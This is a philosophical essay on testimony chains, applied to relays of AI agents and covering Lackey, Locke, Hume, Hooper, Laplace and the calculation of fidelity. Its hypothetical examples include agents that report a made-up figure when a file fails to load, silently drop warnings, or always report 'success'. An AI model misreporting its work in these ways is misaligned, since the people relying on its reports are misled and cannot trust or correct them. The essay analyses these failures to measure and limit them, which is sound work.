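Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample challenges the necessity claim. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a devout creationist who accepts that the scientific evidence is against her view. She thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports, so after consulting reliable sources, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils apparently come to know it from her.

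Robert Audi replies that the pupils are relying on a teacher who would teach whatever the job required. If they are only taking her word, they don't know. If they have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they know, but not purely from testimony. Peter Graham answers that this would rule out nearly everything people learn in classrooms as purely testimonial knowledge, even though classroom teaching is a standard case of testimony.

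Paul Faulkner has a better reply, which weakens the claim so that only the first speaker has to know, not the last. Someone earlier in the chain, such as the biologist behind Stella's textbook, knew about human evolution, and Stella passed that knowledge along without having it herself.

In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel offer a case against the weaker version as well. Three excellent physicists share a religious belief that rules out the existence of a certain particle. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper. The journal sends it to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result, but none of the three believes it. Stella then teaches it to her class, and the pupils seem to be the first people in the chain to know that the particle exists.

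In a 2013 postscript, Burge responded to such cases by saying that the knowledge can belong to the chain collectively, as it does when no single person has control of a whole mathematical proof. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. People learn from instruments that report their readings in words, and nobody insists that the instrument knows what it reports. Horvath discusses a still weaker principle, which has lost most of the original's content and requires only that the first link have access to some source of knowledge other than testimony, and thinks that even this has a counterexample.

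The sufficiency claim has problems too. In another of Lackey's cases, Jill sees an orca and tells Phil about it. She wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have told him the same thing if she had seen nothing. Lackey concludes that Phil doesn't learn from her that there was an orca, even though what she says is true and she knows it.

A fault can make an honest speaker's reports unreliable without affecting what the speaker knows. Fred Dretske describes George, who can always recognize a Medoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux. George can also recognize a Chianti, but he vaguely believes that Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux. When he drinks a Medoc at dinner and tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux, he knows that he did. According to Dretske, the friend doesn't learn it from him, because George would have said the same about a Chianti. Graham and Bachman point out that the false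 belief doesn't damage George's own knowledge of what he drank.

Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, takes these arguments to show that a person's reliability as a speaker matters, rather than their reliability as a believer. Stella is a reliable speaker on evolution, but Jill isn't one on whales.

### A relay that may believe nothing

If the transmission view's necessity claim is right, nobody can get testimonial knowledge from a relay of language models unless the models know things. Supporters of the view can avoid this conclusion by denying that relaying is testimony. Carter and Nickel imagine Ian, aged eight, whose father has laryngitis and can't phone the internet provider. Ian calls instead and repeats the provider's instructions word for word without understanding them, and his father fixes the router. A defender of the transmission view can say that Ian works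 more like a voicemail machine than a witness, and that his father gets the knowledge from the call centre.

That works well for a relay that copies, because the words stay the same and somebody at the other end understood them. But in the water-plant chain, the subagent chose which figures to record, and the summarizer chose which notes to keep. Ian could do his job without knowing what a router is, but a summarizer that treats "fresh water" as a minor detail has made a judgment about corrosion, whether or not it believes anything.

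The weaker version, which requires only the first speaker to know, accounts for the 18 percent figure more easily. The paper's human authors ran the trial, and if they know the result, the models' lack of belief doesn't matter. But suppose the orchestrator also tells the engineer that the coating would pay for itself in six years. It worked that out from the paper and the plant's maintenance costs, and no human calculated it. If models know nothing, the engineer would be the first in the chain who could know this, like one of Stella's physics pupils.

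I think the engineer can know it, if the calculation is right and the system makes such calculations reliably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary example, in which a computer-generated voice phones to warn you of suspicious activity on your credit card. Surely you can learn something from the call. The encyclopedia says the best reply for the transmission view is that learning from machines is not testimonial knowledge. That may be right, but the engineer has the same decision to make whether or not the knowledge counts as testimonial.

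Lackey's lesson therefore applies to AI relays better than the transmission view does. A relay's lack of belief is no objection to its report, but any knowledge it has doesn't guarantee the report either, because the relay may be like Jill. Suppose the subagent read the right row of the paper and reported the 18 percent it found there, but would have written down some other plausible number without comment if the file had failed to load. Its report did depend on the paper this time, but the orchestrator would have got a figure either way. On Lackey's account, the orchestrator learns nothing from the report unless the subagent would have admitted the failure.

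Sometimes a listener gets a true report only by luckily choosing the right speaker. Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions and happens to pick the only reliable person in a neighbourhood of liars and incompetents. She thinks the visitor doesn't come to know the way. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by Jonathan Adler gives a reason to resist this verdict in a similar case. The speaker does know the directions, and the question is whether the traveller learns the way, not whether the traveller knows that the speaker is reliable. That may be fair for one journey, but an orchestrator that repeatedly picks subagents at random from a mostly unreliable directory is unlikely to keep finding reliable ones.

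A later link can also improve a report, but only by adding evidence of its own. In Graham's example, Judy and Trudy are twins who work in a library. Susan, who has never heard of Trudy, sees Judy knock over a statue. She would have mistaken one twin for the other, so she doesn't know that it was Judy. When Bill phones to ask what happened, she tells him it was Judy. Bill was watching Trudy at the time, so he can rule her out, and he ends up knowing something that Susan didn't. In the coating chain, a subagent might be unable to rule out that the journal has retracted the paper, while the orchestrator can check an up-to-date list of retractions.

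### Locke's copies and Hume's printers

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke argued that testimony weakens each time it is passed on. A credible person's account of what they saw is good proof, an equally credible person's report of that account is weaker, and a third person's report of the second is weaker still. As an example, he noted that English courts would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy, however honest the witnesses to it. People misquote one another out of passion, self-interest, inattention or misunderstanding, and nobody can later tell which. He was also annoyed by people who thought opinions grew stronger with age. He argued that if a hundred later writers repeat one witness in turn, the claim still rests on that witness and is weaker than the original testimony.

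Burge's claim that warrant can arrive at full strength applies when every link in the chain does its job. Locke is describing how much a recipient should rely on a report without knowing whether every link did, so the two views are compatible. The engineer doesn't know this about her own chain, so she can accept everything Burge says about good chains and still be less confident than the subagent, because she has to allow for a faulty link. The arithmetic for how much less is in the next section.

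Locke's rule leads to a puzzle about history, which David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). An ancient event reaches modern readers through an enormous number of steps. Many people retold it before the first historian wrote it down, and each copy since then is a new object, which readers can connect with the previous one only by experience. If every step weakens the evidence, then the evidence for all ancient history must eventually disappear, if it hasn't already. But Hume thought it contrary to common sense that later generations could come to doubt that Julius Caesar existed, as long as scholarship and printing continued.

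His answer was that the steps are nearly all alike. Each edition leads to the next by the same process, which depends on the honesty of printers and copyists, so someone who understands one step understands them all. The mind can follow the series easily without picturing each link separately, so a long chain of similar steps weakens belief about as little as a short chain of dissimilar ones.

This explains why people keep believing in Caesar, but it doesn't show that they should. They might believe just as readily if the copies were careless. But if all the links in a chain are of one kind, evidence about that kind applies to every link, so a reader who knows that printers are careful needn't investigate each one. This argument works for software that copies a file from one agent to another. It works much less well for a series of models that each write a new summary, even when they are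 all the same model, because each one is summarizing a different text. A model may accurately summarize a page of notes on corrosion but distort another model's summary of those notes.

Elizabeth Anscombe rejected Hume's picture altogether. As Adler describes her view, historians treat Caesar's assassination as fixed, at least within certain inquiries, and use it to judge whether a chain of reports is accurate. On this view, people's belief in the assassination doesn't depend on having followed a chain of reports back to someone who saw it. C. A. J. Coady, who takes up the worry about disappearing history in *Testimony* (1992), also denies that knowledge of the past has to fade as the chains get longer. One good reason to agree is that reports of famous events come down through more than one chain. Separate writers described Caesar, and coins and inscriptions carry his name.

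The engineer can check a few claims against what she already knows. She knows that steel rusts faster in salt water than in fresh, so if the orchestrator told her otherwise, she would conclude that the chain had failed. But she knows nothing comparable about the coating. One paper reported the 18 percent figure, and it reached her through one chain, so Locke's rule applies almost exactly as he stated it.

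### What a reductionist needs three links away

Reductionists hold that the engineer needs reasons of her own to trust the report, and that these can't rest on testimony. She may have such reasons to trust the orchestrator, since she has checked its answers before. But she has never dealt with the subagent or the summarizer, and may not know they exist.

One solution is for the orchestrator to vet the earlier links, so that reasons to trust it are also reasons to trust what it accepts. Patients often don't investigate a laboratory because they trust their careful doctor not to use a bad one. But this works only if the orchestrator actually vets the earlier links rather than just accepting their reports. If it receives only the summary, it can detect an absurd figure or two conflicting sentences, but not a wrong figure that looks plausible, because it has never seen the paper.

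The other solution is to judge the chain as a single source. The engineer, or a developer acting for her, could test the whole chain on familiar papers, as a developer would test one subagent. If the answers are usually right, she has a direct reason to trust the system without having to judge its parts. I think this is the best way for a reductionist to deal with long chains, and it needs no theory about whether warrant passes from link to link. The drawback, which testing a single agent doesn't have, is that she could lose some of her grounds for trusting the chain without knowing it. This would happen if the developer replaced the summarizer next month and she didn't know there was one.

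She also learns little about why the chain fails from testing it as a whole. If it gets one answer in ten wrong, the subagent might be misreading tables or the summarizer might be dropping conditions. She doesn't need to know which to decide how far to trust the answer, but the developer would need to know to improve the chain.

### Warnings that never reached the recipient

Anti-reductionists ask less of the engineer. They let her believe the answer by default, since she has no reason to doubt it. But an earlier agent may have had a reason. Suppose the coating paper carries a notice from its journal saying that the laboratory is re-examining its scales. The subagent copied the notice into its notes, but the summarizer left it out to save space, and that omission is why the engineer has no reason to doubt the answer.

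In a similar case from Lackey, a neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that implants in her brain have made her vision unreliable. She believes him but continues to trust what she sees. On leaving his office she sees a badger in a field, and later tells her friend Bradley about it without mentioning the surgeon. Lackey thinks that Bradley knows there was a badger even though Millicent doesn't. Millicent has a reason to distrust her eyes that she can't answer, while Bradley has never heard of the surgeon and has good reason to trust his friend.

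If that is right, dropping warnings from a chain can leave the recipient better justified than the sender. This is a weaker reason to drop them than it may seem, since the case is persuasive partly because the warning was wrong and Millicent's eyes worked perfectly. If the implants had damaged her vision and she had guessed right about the badger, few people would say that Bradley knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes defeaters that consist of other things the hearer believes from *factual* defeaters, which defeat a belief by being true, whether or not the hearer has heard of them. The engineer has a factual defeater if the laboratory's scales really were faulty, and is like Bradley if the notice was a mistake. She can't tell which, and she doesn't know that the scales were ever in doubt.

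The encyclopedia also describes *normative* defeaters, the doubts a hearer would have if she had inquired as she should. They are more useful here because they depend on what the engineer could reasonably have found out. If the orchestrator had linked the notes to its answer and she was about to recoat the plant, she should probably have opened them, in which case the missing notice counts against her belief. If nobody kept the notes, it is hard to blame her for not reading them.

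The encyclopedia mentions a stricter idea, which it credits to Green, that a hearer uses a speaker as an agent and should answer for the agent's misbehaviour. If the speaker has a serious unanswered doubt, a hearer who trusts the speaker would share the consequences of that doubt. This sounds harsh on Bradley, who only listened to a friend, but it is more plausible for a company that set up the chain, chose the summarizer and told it to be brief.

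One practical test, drawn from an example of Sanford Goldberg's, is whether someone who heard the report would have corrected it if it were false. Frank throws out any leftover milk each morning but puts the empty carton back in the fridge. Mary, a guest who doesn't know this, sees the carton and tells her son there is milk. That day there is some, because Frank forgot to throw it out. Frank is in the kitchen and hears her, and he would have spoken up if the carton had been empty. Goldberg argues that this makes the son's belief secure, even though Mary didn't know whether there was milk.

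Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt. In a chain of AI systems, this default depends on whether the agents reliably pass on warnings. If they do, the absence of a warning in the final answer is a sign that there was nothing to warn about. If the summarizer cuts warnings whenever space is short, their absence means very little, and an engineer who knows this has a reason to doubt the answer. So someone has to check how the chain handles warnings.

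### Passing the question back to the speaker

If a colleague asks the engineer how she knows that the coating reduces corrosion, she might explain what she knows about the system, or she might say, "Ask the system, it read the paper." Goldberg calls the second reply passing the buck. On this view, a speaker who tells a hearer something takes on part of the responsibility for its being true, so the hearer can send anyone who asks for reasons back to the speaker.

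Both reductionists and anti-reductionists about testimony can accept epistemic buck-passing. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, note that Goldberg used it to argue that even reductionists can regard testimony as a unique source of knowledge. They distinguish a weaker notion of buck-passing from a stronger one, and use the stronger one to defend anti-reductionism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Goldberg's position, a hearer who passes the buck still has something to do. A client may leave legal questions to a lawyer but still has to choose the lawyer sensibly. Goldberg includes a similar demand in his conditions for testimonial knowledge. According to a review of his book *Anti-Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the speaker must be reliable, and the hearer must be reliable at understanding what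 speakers mean and at telling good speakers from bad.

If the engineer asks whether a claim is right, her question has to go back through every link in the chain. The orchestrator can refer it to the summarizer, which can refer it to the subagent, the only one that had the paper open. Only the orchestrator gave the engineer its assurance, so with respect to the subagent, she is more like someone who overheard a conversation. That needn't make her belief any worse. Lackey describes an eavesdropper who hears a friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open, and whose belief seems as well supported as yours. But unlike you, the eavesdropper can't ask your friend, "Are you sure?"

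By the time the colleague asks, the subagent has probably finished its task and its conversation has closed. The developer can start the same model again, but the new run has no memory of reading the paper. If the engineer asks whether it took the figure from the right row, it can answer confidently without any basis. With a saved transcript, it can look up which pages the earlier run opened, but so can anyone else who has the transcript. If it reads the paper again, it becomes a new originator, and its answer is evidence about the paper, not about what the first subagent did.

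Historians can rarely question their witnesses, because most of them are dead. They prefer documents written at the time to later retellings, and they look for remains, such as coins, that don't depend on anyone's word. The engineer's equivalents are the paper, the subagent's original notes and the logs. The paper will usually still be available, but the notes and logs survive only if a developer decided beforehand to keep them.

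That leaves the person or company that built the chain. They took on some responsibility when they offered its answers to other people, and they can still be reached next week. If they have measured how often the system reports papers accurately, they can tell the engineer. But without the notes, they can't tell her what the journal printed beside the coating paper's results.

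## Calculating how much confidence each relay removes

If the engineer knows how often each model in her chain accurately passes on what it receives, she can calculate how far to trust the answer. George Hooper, an English clergyman, gave a rule for this in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, which he published anonymously in 1699. Suppose someone brings you news of a £1,200 gift, and you would pay up to a sixth of it to insure against the news being false. The news is then worth £1,000 to you, which means you are five sixths certain of it. If it reaches you through a second, equally credible reporter, it is worth five sixths of £1,000, or about £833. With a third such reporter, it is worth about £694.

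Hooper compared the loss of certainty to discounting money at compound interest. At 6 percent, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half as much today. So if each reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty, about half of it is left after the twelfth reporter. If each passes on 100/101, about half is left after the seventieth.

Each link in a chain of AI systems has a *fidelity*, the probability that it passes on what it received without changing the content. If each of n links has fidelity f, multiplying their fidelities gives fⁿ.

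### Why the product falls too far

Hooper wrote that after twelve such transmissions it would be "an equal Lay, whether the Report be true or no", meaning an even bet. But if each of n links works with probability f, independently of the others, fⁿ is the probability that every link worked, and a claim can be true even though a link failed.

The engineer's prior that a new coating cuts corrosion by a tenth or more is 30 percent. Suppose she hears that this one does through a chain in which each link has a fidelity of 100/106, and she takes the product of the fidelities as her confidence. After 21 links the product is 29 percent, so the report would leave her less confident than if she had heard nothing. After 100 links it is 0.3 percent, so the same report would leave her almost certain that the coating doesn't work.

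People have taken such results literally. In *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhuilier report that the Scottish mathematician John Craig, using a different law of decay, calculated that belief in the written gospels would die out in 3150. They rejected Craig's law, but to defend their own use of the plain product they needed an axiom: "Each non-proven fact is of a null probability." If a claim has no chance of being true without the testimony, belief in it can safely fall to zero. Prevost and Lhuilier admitted that most attested facts don't seem to fit the axiom, because people have other evidence for them. The engineer's experience with other coatings is evidence of this kind.

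The product can sensibly be read as a measure of support. In *The combination of evidence*, Shafer (1986) treats Hooper's work as the simplest example of combining evidence with belief functions. In that approach, a number measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and the remainder needn't count against it. After twelve of Hooper's reporters, the news would have a support of one half, and the other half would support neither the news nor its denial. This reading is consistent, but it doesn't tell the engineer how probable the claim is.

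### Adding what the recipient already believed

To calculate a probability, we have to specify what a link does when it fails. For simplicity, we assume that it draws a claim at random from the prior distribution, so it makes each claim with the probability the recipient would have given that claim beforehand. A language model that couldn't open the coating paper might do roughly this if it wrote down a typical result for a coating. We also assume that the source is correct and that the links fail independently.

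With probability fⁿ, every link works and the final report matches the source. Otherwise, at least one link failed. Whichever failed last replaced everything before it with a claim of its own, and the later links copied that claim. It has no connection with the facts of this case, so it is true with probability p, the recipient's prior. The recipient's belief should therefore be

fⁿ + (1 − fⁿ)p.

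She can apply this after hearing the report because failed links make the claim just as often as working ones, so the claim itself is no clue to whether the chain worked. With a fidelity of 0.95 and a prior of 0.2, the results are:

| Links | Probability that every link worked | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

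Belief now falls towards 0.2 instead of zero. Each relay removes 5 percent of whatever confidence the report still adds to the prior, so later relays remove less than early ones. In this example the first relay removes four percentage points and the twentieth only one and a half. As with compound interest, you can estimate how many relays it takes to halve the added confidence by dividing 70 by the percentage lost at each one. That gives about 14 relays at a fidelity of 0.95 and 70 at 0.99.

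If each of the three links in the engineer's chain has a fidelity of 0.95, and her prior is 0.3, she should be 90 percent confident that the paper reports a reduction of at least 10 percent. She should be about 86 percent confident that the paper's figure is exactly 18 percent. Hardly anyone would have guessed that number beforehand, so its prior is close to zero and her confidence should be close to the product of the three fidelities. Correcting for the prior matters most for claims that could easily have been true anyway.

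Fidelity also depends on whether it is measured for a whole message or for one claim in it. Hooper considered a narrative with six equally notable details and a reporter whose credibility for all six together is 5/6. If a failure spoils only one detail, and is equally likely to spoil any of them, the chance that a given detail is spoiled is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The reporter's credibility for that detail is therefore 35/36. Over five links, the probability that the whole narrative survives falls to 40 percent, while the probability for a single detail is still 87 percent. A developer who counts every summary with an error as a failure will get a fidelity estimate that is too low for any single fact in the summary.

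### Laplace's tickets and the careless witness

Pierre-Simon Laplace used both rules in the same book. Early in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagines a chain of twenty witnesses, each reliable with probability 9/10, and says that the event they report has a probability of less than 1/8. He compares the effect to looking at an object through several panes of glass. Much later in the book, he corrects the calculation: if the event had some probability of its own, a long chain brings belief back to that probability.

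The derivation is in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. Someone draws one ticket from an urn of N tickets, and a chain of witnesses passes on its number. Each witness repeats the number they heard with probability v, and otherwise names one of the other tickets at random. If y is the probability that the chain has the right number so far, then after one more witness it is

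vy + (1 − v)(1 − y)/(N − 1).

The second term covers the case where the chain already had a wrong number and the new witness, in changing it, happens to name the right one. After r witnesses the probability is

1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × ((Nv − 1)/(N − 1))ʳ.

As the chain gets longer, this probability approaches 1/N, the ticket's probability before any report. With infinitely many tickets, the probability becomes the product vʳ, so that product works well for precise figures, which have many possible values.

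Laplace's formula is the same as the corrected rule if p is 1/N and f is (Nv − 1)/(N − 1). The values of v and f differ because a Laplacian witness who fails always changes the number, whereas a link that draws from the prior is sometimes right by luck. This matters when estimating f from tests. If a model correctly relays 95 percent of answers to yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, its f is 0.90, because guessing in a tenth of cases and getting half of those right would produce the same score. Using 0.95 as f would give a belief of 0.80 after ten links, when it should be 0.67. With a hundred possible answers, the difference between v and f almost disappears.

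Prevost and Lhuilier noticed that when only two answers are possible, a second lie reverses the first and restores the truth. If one witness reports to another and each tells the truth five times in six, the final answer will be right 26 times in 36, 25 times because both told the truth and once because both lied. They thought historians and judges would have little use for this, because most facts are complicated and a second falsehood rarely undoes the first. Likewise, a second error in a corrosion figure will usually produce a different wrong figure.

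The idea that a failed link is uninformative rather than false goes back to Johann Heinrich Lambert. Prevost and Lhuilier explain that Lambert divided a witness's statements into true, false and "insignificant" ones, which are careless statements about things the witness hardly knows. Prevost and Lhuilier applied this to chains and concluded that a single insignificant statement makes the whole chain insignificant, and that a long enough chain almost certainly contains one. A recipient who has learned nothing from the chain should go back to what she believed before, which is why the corrected rule includes p.

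### When failed links prefer one answer

Suppose an orchestrator assigns a task that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the report of the outcome comes back through five links, each with a fidelity of 0.95. This time, a link that fails always writes "success". Out of 1,000 tasks, 600 succeed, and the chain reports all of them as successes. Of the 400 tasks that fail, the chain reports about 310 correctly and about 90 as successes. A report of success is therefore right in about 600 of 690 cases, so the orchestrator should believe it with a confidence of about 0.87. Every report of failure is right, so the orchestrator should fully believe it.

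If failed links had followed the prior, the same reports of success and failure would have deserved confidence of 0.91 and 0.86. Because failed links always write "success" instead, a single discount for the whole chain would put too much confidence in reports of success and too little in reports of failure. Lengthening the chain makes reports of failure rarer but no less credible. With twenty links, the orchestrator would hear of only 36 percent of the failures. Reports of failure deserve full confidence only if failed links never write "failure". If they did so one time in twenty, a report of failure after five links would deserve 0.98.

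*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* discusses a witness with a similar bias. The witness announces that the highest number in an urn was drawn, and has an interest in saying so. Suppose the urn holds a hundred numbers, and the witness tells the truth nine times in ten but names the highest number in half of the lies. The
announcement then has only about a 15 percent chance of being true. If the lies were spread evenly over the wrong numbers, the chance would be 90 percent.

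The same calculation works for missing warnings. Suppose one paper in ten carries a notice like the one about the laboratory's scales, and no link ever invents such a notice. If each of the engineer's three links passes on a notice 80 percent of the time, then hearing of no notice lowers the probability that the paper had one from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If each link passes it on 99 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent, and she can almost assume that there was no notice.

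### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the report. In the example of the biased links, a report of success is certain if the task succeeded and has a probability of 0.226 if it failed, so the ratio is about 4.4. The prior odds of 1.5 to 1 become 6.6 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.87.

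For a chain whose failed links make the claim with probability q, the likelihood ratio is

1 + fⁿ / ((1 − fⁿ)q).

When q equals the prior, this gives the same answers as the corrected rule. At a fidelity of 0.95 and a prior of 0.2, the ratio is about 18 after five links, 8.5 after ten and 3.8 after twenty. But if failed links would make this claim only one time in a hundred, the ratio after twenty links is 57 and belief is 0.93 instead of 0.49. So a detail that a failed link would rarely produce can remain strong evidence after a long chain. Laplace warned in *De la probabilité des témoignages* that some errors may be more likely than others, because people more easily mistake one ticket for another that resembles it. Someone who hears "81 percent" should consider how easily a link could have reversed the digits of 18.

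Lawyers face similar chains when a witness repeats what someone else said. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), worked out likelihood ratios for such evidence from each witness's *hit rate*, which is how often the witness reports an event that happened, and *false-positive rate*, which is how often the witness reports it when it didn't happen. In a chain of models, subtracting the false-positive rate from the hit rate gives f. A failed link answers the same way whatever it received, so it adds equally to both rates, and the difference comes entirely from the links that worked. For example, a model that writes "success" for 98 percent of the successes reported to it and 8 percent of the failures has an f of 0.90. These differences multiply along a chain regardless of which answer the failed links tend to give, but the likelihood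 ratio also depends on that tendency.

Schum and Martin also show that testimony against a witness's own preference gains value, as the report of failure did above. They point out that a biased witness needn't be lying. In their analysis, a statement from an unobservant witness who is very reluctant to make it can be as good evidence as the same statement from a sharp observer who is eager to make it.

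Schum and Martin separate the testimony from the event it describes, and the event from the conclusion someone wants to draw. The engineer has a message saying that the paper reports a reduction of a tenth or more, but she needs to know whether the coating achieves one. Suppose 80 percent of papers on coatings that do would report such a result, and 20 percent of papers on coatings that don't. If she read the result herself, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and her belief would rise from 30 to 63 percent. If the result came through three links that are each 95 percent reliable, and failed links claim such a result 30 percent of the time, the ratio would be 3.4 and her belief would rise to 59 percent. In this case the paper limits her confidence much more than the relays do, since shortening the chain could raise her belief by at most four percentage points.

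Reports of rare events lose more of their value as evidence when they pass through a chain. If the two percentages are 8 and 2 instead, the ratio for someone who reads the paper is still 4. But if failed links produce the claim as often as before, the ratio through the chain is only 1.9, because many of the messages reporting this rarer result now come from failures. Schum and Martin conclude that a rarer event may need a more credible source. They also find that a weak link does the same damage anywhere in a line of reasoning, provided that each stage depends only on the stage next to it.

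Schum and Martin note that a hearsay witness may also have made up the earlier speaker's statement. An orchestrator that writes "the subagent found 18 percent" makes one claim about the paper and another about the subagent, and either could be made up. A developer who tests fidelity only on messages that arrived will miss cases where a link reports a message it never received.

There is some evidence that working through the steps improves people's judgement. Schum and Martin had 20 people weigh the evidence in a trial. When the participants judged each item as a whole and one witness contradicted another, they ignored the second witness or counted the contradiction as support 48 percent of the time. When they estimated the separate probabilities and the researchers combined them by formula, the results reflected the contradictions.

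### What a relay can add

In information theory, the *data-processing inequality* says that if a message depends on the source only through an earlier message, it can't carry more information about the source than the earlier message did. Information here means *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this result to language models. When an agent writes a message based on a body of text, the message leaves, on average, at least as much uncertainty about the correct answer as the full text did.

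The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of information. If each link has a fidelity of 0.95, a report retains about 0.49 bits after five links, 0.28 after ten and less than 0.1 after twenty. Systems further down the chain cannot recover the lost information from the message alone, however capable they are.

A relay can still be useful, because the inequality covers only what a message contains, not what a reader can do with it. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats each relay as compression, which helps when it removes distracting text and hurts when it removes something the next agent needed. According to *PACE* (2026), a single agent's advantage over a multi-agent system depends on both having the same token budget for reasoning and on the single agent handling long texts equally well. An orchestrator that has trouble following an eleven-page paper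 may answer better from a good half-page summary, even though the paper contains everything in the summary.

A relay can also add evidence of its own, as when the orchestrator checks a list of retractions. The inequality then no longer limits the relay to the information it received. In a way, a summarizer also adds evidence when it flags "81 percent" as doubtful because it learned in training that coatings rarely perform that well.

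### Where the assumptions fail

Research on attacks also uses the plain product. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) gives the probability that a chain of d agents is incorrect as 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ, where V is the probability that each agent returns an incorrect result under attack. If V is 0.05, the chain is incorrect 23 percent of the time with five agents and 64 percent with twenty. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all agents have the same error rate, and that the chain is wrong exactly when at least one agent is. With a prior of 0.2, the corrected rule gives lower figures of 18 and 51 percent, because a failed link can still make a true claim. Maloyan also allows for later agents making up for earlier errors, in which case the formula gives only an upper limit, which the thesis calls coarse.

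Links that are copies of one model probably don't fail independently. If five copies all fail on the same 5 percent of papers, the chain fails on 5 percent of papers, not the 23 percent predicted by assuming independence. Maloyan notes that models from the same family often share biases, and that if their errors tend to occur together in the right statistical sense, the chain fails no more often than the formula predicts. With three or more agents, correlation between each pair's errors isn't enough to guarantee this. A lower average failure rate also doesn't help someone whose paper is one of the difficult ones.

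The formulas also treat f as known. Suppose a developer thinks that the fidelity of every link is either 0.99 or 0.91, with equal chances. With a prior of 0.2, the developer's belief after twenty links should be 0.59, the average of the results for the two fidelities (0.85 and 0.32). Using the average fidelity, 0.95, would wrongly give 0.49. Finding out which fidelity is correct would take many spot checks, but it would change the developer's belief far more than removing a few links.

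An experiment in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) gives fairly good support to the assumption that later links make no repairs, since a planted wrong name usually survived every later relay. It gives less support to the assumption that all links are equally faithful. A strong model lost little information, and most of that loss happened when it first put the facts into the required format.

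Fidelity can also differ between facts in the same message. Prevost and Lhuilier contrast Caesar's victory over Pompey with yesterday's noon reading on an observatory thermometer. They would doubt the reading at third or fourth hand, because people pay little attention to such things when they pass them on. A summarizer may treat "fresh water" as that kind of detail. If the developer has counted only errors in percentages, the engineer still doesn't know the fidelity for the test conditions.

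## Measuring how much real chains of models lose

A developer has to measure how often the links in a particular chain fail, rather than assume a fidelity such as 0.95 because it is convenient for arithmetic. The most direct way is to send facts with known correct values through the chain and check them after every link.

### Planting facts and counting what survives

For the water plant's chain, the developer could write fifty short papers about imaginary coatings and choose ten facts in each to follow, such as the percentage, the number of samples, the kind of water and whether the result is preliminary. The coatings should be imaginary because a model might reproduce the right figure from a real paper in its training data without opening the file. The figures should also be hard to guess, so that a link can't easily restore a lost one by luck. The developer then runs the chain on each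 paper, saves every message, and looks for the ten facts in the subagent's notes, the summary and the orchestrator's answer to see which link lost which facts.

A fact can arrive correct, wrong or not at all, and the developer should count wrong and missing facts separately. Summarizers are supposed to leave things out, so the developer should decide beforehand which facts they must keep, such as "fresh water" for a plant by the sea.

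It also matters whether the sender had the fact right. Suppose a sender passes on 1,000 facts, of which 100 are wrong. One summarizer spoils 18 of the 900 correct facts and repeats all 100 errors. Another, which has its own copy of the paper, spoils 90 of the correct facts and corrects all but 28 of the errors. Both end up with 118 wrong facts, so they look equally good if you count only the total. If the sender had 400 facts wrong instead, the same rates would leave the first summarizer with 412 wrong facts and the second with 172.

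Let a be the share of the sender's correct facts that the receiver gets wrong, and b the share of the sender's wrong facts that are still wrong afterwards. If a share e of the facts was wrong before the link, the share after it is

a(1 − e) + be.

For the first summarizer, a is 0.02 and b is 1. A chain of such links loses 2 percent of its remaining correct facts at each link and never recovers any. For the second, a is 0.10 and b is 0.28, and a chain of such links would settle at about 12 percent of facts wrong, however long it grew. The difference b − a is the fidelity f in the decay formulas, which is 0.98 for the first summarizer and 0.18 for the second. If a link can consult the paper, low fidelity means that its output depends mostly on the paper rather than the message, which is not a defect.

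A good sender makes few mistakes, so b is harder to measure than a. If the sender gets 2 percent of 500 facts wrong, the developer has only ten cases to learn from. The developer can create more by editing messages between links, for instance changing 18 to 81, and checking whether the next agent notices. Zeng's planted wrong name was a test of this kind. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the errors models make themselves, so the two kinds are worth counting separately.

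Five hundred facts from fifty papers are also less evidence than they seem. If a file fails to load, all ten of its facts go wrong together, so the developer will learn more from a hundred papers with five facts each.

### Estimating the risk from the messages

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction between right and wrong senders to estimate how likely an agent's answer is to be wrong. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, treats an upstream error as contamination, so for a given receiver, a riskier sender can never lower the estimated risk. This misses cases where a wrong message leads the receiver to the right answer.

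After each exchange, the estimator gives the receiver a score based on signs of uncertainty in the receiver's answer, such as its stated confidence. A small neural network then takes an encoding of both agents' messages and produces two adjustments, one for the case where the sender was right and one for the case where it was wrong. Since nobody knows which case applies, the estimator averages the adjustments, weighting them by the sender's estimated risk. It adds the result to the receiver's score and uses the receiver's new risk at the next link.

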